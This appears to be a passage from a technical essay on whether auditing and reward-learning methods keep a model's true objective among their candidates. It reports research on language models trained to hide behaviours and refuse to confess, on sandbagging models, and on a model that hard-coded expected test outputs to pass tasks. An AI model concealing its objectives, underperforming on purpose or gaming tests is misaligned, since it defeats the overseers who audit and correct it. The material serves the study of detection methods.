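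A method that keeps the true objective in every test may still have a substantial loss rate. If it loses the true objective with probability q, it keeps it in all of n independent tests with probability (1 − q)^n. For 20 tests, this probability is still 5% when q is about 14%. So even if the method keeps the true objective in all 20 tests, its loss rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

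| Result | Highest plausible loss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 survivals in 20 tests | 13.9% |
| 19 survivals in 20 tests | 21.6% |
| 59 survivals in 59 tests | 5.0% |
| 299 survivals in 299 tests | 1.0% |

These limits assume that the tests are independent and that the planted cases resemble those the method will later be used on. Running a method 20 times on one planted model doesn't count as 20 independent tests, because the true objective is the same in every run.

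### Audits of models with planted objectives

Researchers plant objectives in language models because the ground truth for naturally arising misalignment is often unknown, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains. Some of the first audits were games for human teams. In one that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams found the hidden objective of a model that exploited flaws in its reward. In another, by Taylor and colleagues, none of ten detection methods reliably identified models that were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

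People can't replay such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which produced 56 models, and taught all of them not to confess. The agent questions a model and then submits ten guesses, and an AI grader checks whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. This measures survival, since only one of the ten guesses has to be right.

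| What the agent could use | Runs with the truth among the ten guesses |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words, and text completion has it continue plain text instead of answering as an assistant. In the scaffolded versions, a second AI model writes many varied inputs for the tool. Without scaffolding, both tools did about as well as ordinary chat. Honesty steering, which changes the model's activations to make it more honest, did harm because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them.

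Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned the planted behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models that had learned it from example conversations and received the stronger training. A survival rate measured on one kind of model may therefore not apply to another. The 56 models also contain only 14 different planted behaviours, so they provide less evidence about new behaviours than 56 unrelated cases would.

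In some failed runs, the agent had good evidence but never thought of the right explanation, so the true objective was missing from the candidates even though no constraint had eliminated it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The agent saw sparse autoencoder features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but it asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

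In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used planted truths to build an auditing tool. They trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained a small set of extra weights, the adapter, that makes any of these models describe its own behaviour. On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the improvement may be only one percentage point.

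The adapter also had mixed success with a copy of the reward-exploiting model from the human game. It drew out 16 of the model's 52 known behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter. But the model's answers never included the objective behind all of these behaviours, which was to score well with reward models. An auditor could therefore collect many correct findings about a model and still not have its true objective among the candidates.

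The adapter also produces false reports. It described sandbagging in 33.0% of responses from the two sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' game, and in 15.8% of responses from models with other hidden behaviours. If one model in ten sandbagged, a single report of sandbagging would raise the probability that a model was sandbagging from 10% to only about 19%.

### How planted objectives differ from natural ones

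Planted objectives may be unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that had received extra training on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text and compared the activations on the first few tokens. An AI agent that saw these differences and could ask the models five questions identified the broad objective in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't see the differences.

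Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data also weakened the traces, though sometimes the model then learned the planted facts less well. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted objective.

A natural objective may also have been in the model from the start, which leaves the auditor with no version without it for comparison. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two planted behaviours. They found that 22–26% of responses reported the behaviour when it was added after the adapter was trained, but only 8–10% did when the model used to train the adapter already had it.

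Planted tests can also be too harsh. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the quirks their base model already had, so an agent could find a real fault and get no credit because it wasn't the planted one. Still, a failure on a planted case is probably more informative than a success, because a method that loses an objective that leaves a clear trace is unlikely to do better on one that leaves no clear trace.

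### Testing whether any candidate fits

In real cases, nobody knows the true objective, but a fit test can give warning signs that it is missing. If every remaining candidate predicts the person's behaviour badly, the true objective is probably not among them. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) developed such a test for robots that learn from people in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*.

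Their robot assumes that a person chooses a path x for its arm with a probability proportional to

e^(−β × θ·Φ(x)),

where Φ(x) lists features of the path, such as its distance from a laptop, and θ lists how much the person dislikes each one. This is Boltzmann rationality with costs instead of rewards. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it together with θ. They hold the length of θ at 1, because otherwise doubling θ and halving β would make no difference.

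Suppose there are 100 possible paths. With β = 0, every candidate gives each path a probability of 1%. A candidate that explains the person's path well can give it more than 1% with a higher β, while one that explains it badly gives it a lower probability as β rises. If no candidate can give the path more than 1%, the evidence favours a β near zero for all of them. The robot can then ignore the input or stop and ask what the person wants.

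Bobu and colleagues first asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup. The robot's candidate objectives covered efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right objective. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own body, which none of the candidates covered, the robot had low confidence in every candidate.

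The test could also fail to detect that the true objective was missing. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that those people cared about the laptop. The test also came close to a false alarm. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, whereas the robot's formula favoured dropping straight to the table and staying there. The true objective was among the candidates, but one demonstration wasn't enough to identify it clearly, though all 12 together were.

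The robot also has to interpret pushes while it is moving, which requires a faster calculation. Bobu and colleagues compare the person's push, u, with u*, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

estimated β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ sets how much people dislike effort. Let k be 7, λ be 1 and the squared size of the push be 10. If the smallest equivalent push has a squared size of 9, the estimate is 3.5. If it is 2, the estimate is 0.44. The second case could be a push that is mostly sideways but lowers the cup slightly. That is an inefficient way to lower the cup, so the person probably wanted something else.

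In the user study, another 12 people corrected the height or angle of the cup. Bobu and colleagues compared their method with one that keeps β fixed and learns from every push. Regret here is the gap between the features of the robot's path and those of the ideal path.

| | Robot knows the relevant feature | Robot lacks the relevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret with estimated β | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower (p = 0.001) |
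| Distance the learned weights moved | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Shorter (p = 0.0025) |

Participants noticed less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046). They reported no significant difference in how well the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted. This makes sense because the method only stops the robot from drawing false conclusions about the features it has and can't supply a missing one.

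Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong candidate can explain the input fairly well, especially when the robot has a large and flexible set of candidates. They recommend collecting more varied input, because a single wrong candidate is less likely to explain all of it. More input of the same kind may not help. In the example of the reader's ratings, a model that left out accuracy fitted perfectly. Spuriously precise intervals pass specification tests for a similar reason. The method also can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong Boltzmann model, so a user who sees a low β can't tell from it which to fix.

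### Finding out what is missing

Later work tries to identify the cause of a poor fit. In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023) distinguish a missing feature from one that the robot has learned badly. For example, if a vase stood on the laptop during training and somebody then moves the laptop, the robot may not know which of the two to avoid. In their method, the robot uses the person's corrections to work out which object the learned feature should follow, and asks the person to teach a new feature only if it has nothing suitable. If the robot added a feature after every poor fit, its list of features would keep growing and it would be more likely to learn from coincidences.

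In other cases the robot represents a feature, but the person paid it little attention while demonstrating. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to hold steady the features they are controlling. The robot names the features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, these demonstrations raised the normalized reward by 0.021. New demonstrations without any explanation lowered it by 0.018, and those that people gave after watching the robot's attempt lowered it by 0.016.

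Five months later, in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the same group replaced the new demonstrations with choices between two paths that differ in the neglected feature. In simulations with few questions, this method performed up to 30.8% better than the standard way of choosing questions.

Both methods start from a preset list of features, so neither would detect a concern missing from it. Both also use a language model to select the features that matter for the task. The earlier method deletes the features the language model labels irrelevant, which excludes any true reward that depends on them. The later method only makes large weights on those features improbable, so a person's choices could still restore them. But if the robot also tells people to concentrate on the neglected features, it assumes that they ignore everything else, so their choices can't correct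 a mistake by the language model.

### Allowing for wrong labels

A few wrong labels can remove the true reward even if every other assumption is correct. Suppose 5% of preference labels are wrong at random. A rule that discards a candidate the first time it disagrees with a label keeps the true reward through 50 comparisons with probability 0.95^50, or about 0.08. Allowing up to six disagreements raises this probability to about 0.99.

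The tolerant rule also keeps more false candidates. A reward that disagrees with the true one on a sixth of comparisons contradicts about 20% of the labels, and the rule keeps it about one time in ten.

| Labels that the candidate contradicts | Survival with no errors allowed | Survival with up to six errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (the true reward) | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 0.00001 | 0.10 |
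| 30% | Almost 0 | 0.003 |

The limit has to grow with the number of comparisons. Over 500 comparisons, the true reward will contradict about 25 labels, so a limit of six would almost certainly remove it. A limit of 37 would again keep it about 99% of the time. That limit is 7.4% of the labels instead of 12%, so the rule becomes more selective. A candidate that contradicts 10% of labels on average now survives only about 3% of the time.

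In practice, the researcher may not know the error rate. Agnostic active learning deals with this by dropping Tosh and Dasgupta's assumption that some candidate fits every label. A typical method calculates a range of plausible error rates for each candidate and removes a candidate only when its whole range is above another's. With high probability, the candidate with the lowest real error rate then survives, whether that rate is 0%, 5% or 30%.

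The surviving candidate is the true objective only if the true objective contradicts the fewest labels. This holds when errors are random and affect less than half the labels, but can fail when the errors follow a pattern. Suppose all the wrong labels come from people choosing the longer answer when they don't understand the subject. A candidate that rewards length in exactly those cases contradicts no labels, while the true objective contradicts 5% of them. With enough comparisons, even the cautious rule will remove the true objective.

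### Relaxing constraints

Another check is to drop or loosen each constraint in turn and see which candidates return. In the example of the two delivery drivers, the candidate rewards are for time (the truth), scenery (A) and tolls (B). Suppose the observer wrongly assumes that the first driver, who doesn't know about the tunnel, is within 0.05 of the best route, and correctly assumes that the second is within 0.1.

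| Constraints in use | Rewards that remain |
|---|---|
| Both drivers | None |
| Second driver only | B and the truth |
| First driver only | A |

No reward satisfies both constraints, so at least one of them is false. Dropping either constraint leaves rewards that satisfy the other, but the two sets of rewards don't overlap. An observer who tried dropping only one constraint could report a confident answer without discovering that dropping the other gives a contradictory one.

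In *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models*, Li, Kédagni and Mourifié (2024) prove that when the data refute a model, two selections of its implications can produce sets of parameter values that don't overlap. Economists often use only some of a model's implications because they can't calculate the exact set of parameter values it allows. Researchers generally consider this safe because the resulting set is larger and always contains the exact one. But the exact set is empty if the data refute the model, and since every set contains the empty set, containing it guarantees nothing about the larger set. The paper also gives conditions under which the sets can't be disjoint.

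One proposal is to find every minimal relaxation that makes the model consistent with the data, and report all the values that at least one of these relaxations allows. For the drivers, this gives A, B and the true objective. The observer again has three candidates, which accurately reflects the uncertainty when the data don't show which constraint is false.

This remedy protects against errors that the data can reveal. If the observer had given the first driver a bound of 0.1, the model would have seemed consistent and needed no relaxation, because the false reward B fits both drivers at that bound. Dropping each constraint in turn would still have been worthwhile, because the true reward becomes a candidate again when the first driver's constraint is dropped. The observer couldn't conclude from this that the reward is true, but would learn that only one assumption about one driver rules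 it out.

Dropping constraints one at a time fails if the true objective violates two of them. The observer would have to drop both together, and 20 constraints make 190 pairs. It is more practical to start with the constraints that have the weakest support.

### Keeping conflicting rewards in play

When two sources of evidence about an objective conflict, it is sometimes best to keep both candidates. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of a woman who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. A method that learns from her words and one that learns from her choices will reach different conclusions, possibly both with high confidence, and at least one must be wrong.

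The usual way to combine two sources is to multiply their probabilities, which works badly if one source is mistaken. Suppose one source estimates a weight of 0 and the other a weight of 10, each with a standard error of 1. If both errors follow normal distributions, multiplying gives an estimate of 5 with a standard error of 0.7. The 95% interval runs from 3.6 to 6.4 and excludes both original estimates. The combined estimate looks more precise than either source because the calculation assumes both are reliable.

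Krasheninnikov and colleagues prefer to retreat to a broader set of rewards, which they suggest should include every reward that takes each of its weights from one source or the other. Suppose there are ten features, and each source has a 10% chance of getting each weight wrong, independently of the other source. A single source gets all ten weights right only 35% of the time. The set of combinations contains the true reward 90% of the time, but it can have as many as 1,024 members. If the two sources always make the same mistakes, the set contains the true reward only 35% of the time.

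Even this set can be too small. In another of their examples, an assistant chooses among four flights, which cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours. The customer says that time matters most, which suggests weights of −1 on cost and −9 on time, but her past choices suggest −9 on cost and −1 on time. The $9 flight is best under the first reward and the $1 flight under the second. Combining the cost weight from one with the time weight from the other makes the $2 flight best. The $6 flight is best only if an hour matters between 1.33 and 3 times as much as a dollar, and neither the original rewards nor the combinations have a ratio in that range. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore also want the set to include all the trade-offs between the two original ones.

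They recognize that such a broad set makes it harder to act. When both sources support the same behaviour, assuming it is right is useful, but this excludes the true reward if both are wrong. They recommend their main method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, when an agent has to act on the result. They recommend a variant when keeping the true reward matters more, especially if the agent will use the reward in a new environment.

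### Acting on every plausible candidate

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a safety check that runs before an AI system acts. The check can block an action if it finds a still-plausible hypothesis that predicts a high probability of harm, even if the most probable hypothesis predicts no harm.

This protects people only if the true hypothesis still counts as plausible. A standard result in probability theory is that if the data come from the true hypothesis, the probability that its posterior ever falls to a fraction δ of its prior is at most δ. For example, if the true hypothesis has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, its posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to 0.05%. A check that considers every hypothesis above 0.05% therefore has at least a 95% chance of including the true one throughout.

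To stay among the candidates, the true hypothesis must have a prior above zero and predict the data correctly. The second condition failed for the cyclist with the sign outside his house. The observer's model of the cyclist's behaviour was false, so the posterior probability of his true reward fell below any reasonable threshold.

A low threshold also makes the check require more computation. As many as 2,000 hypotheses can have a posterior of 0.05%, and the check may have to examine all of them for every action. A low threshold may also cause the check to block too many safe actions. If 100 false hypotheses remain and each wrongly predicts harm from 1% of safe actions, independently of the others, together they would block about 63% of safe actions.

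An agent can reduce this drawback by asking questions that would eliminate some of the hypotheses. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the agent should start on useful tasks while it is still uncertain, since nobody wants a household robot that must learn how they would like their walls painted before it will bake a cake. They also suggest that it should pause to learn more before any step that would prevent it from pursuing one of the remaining rewards later.
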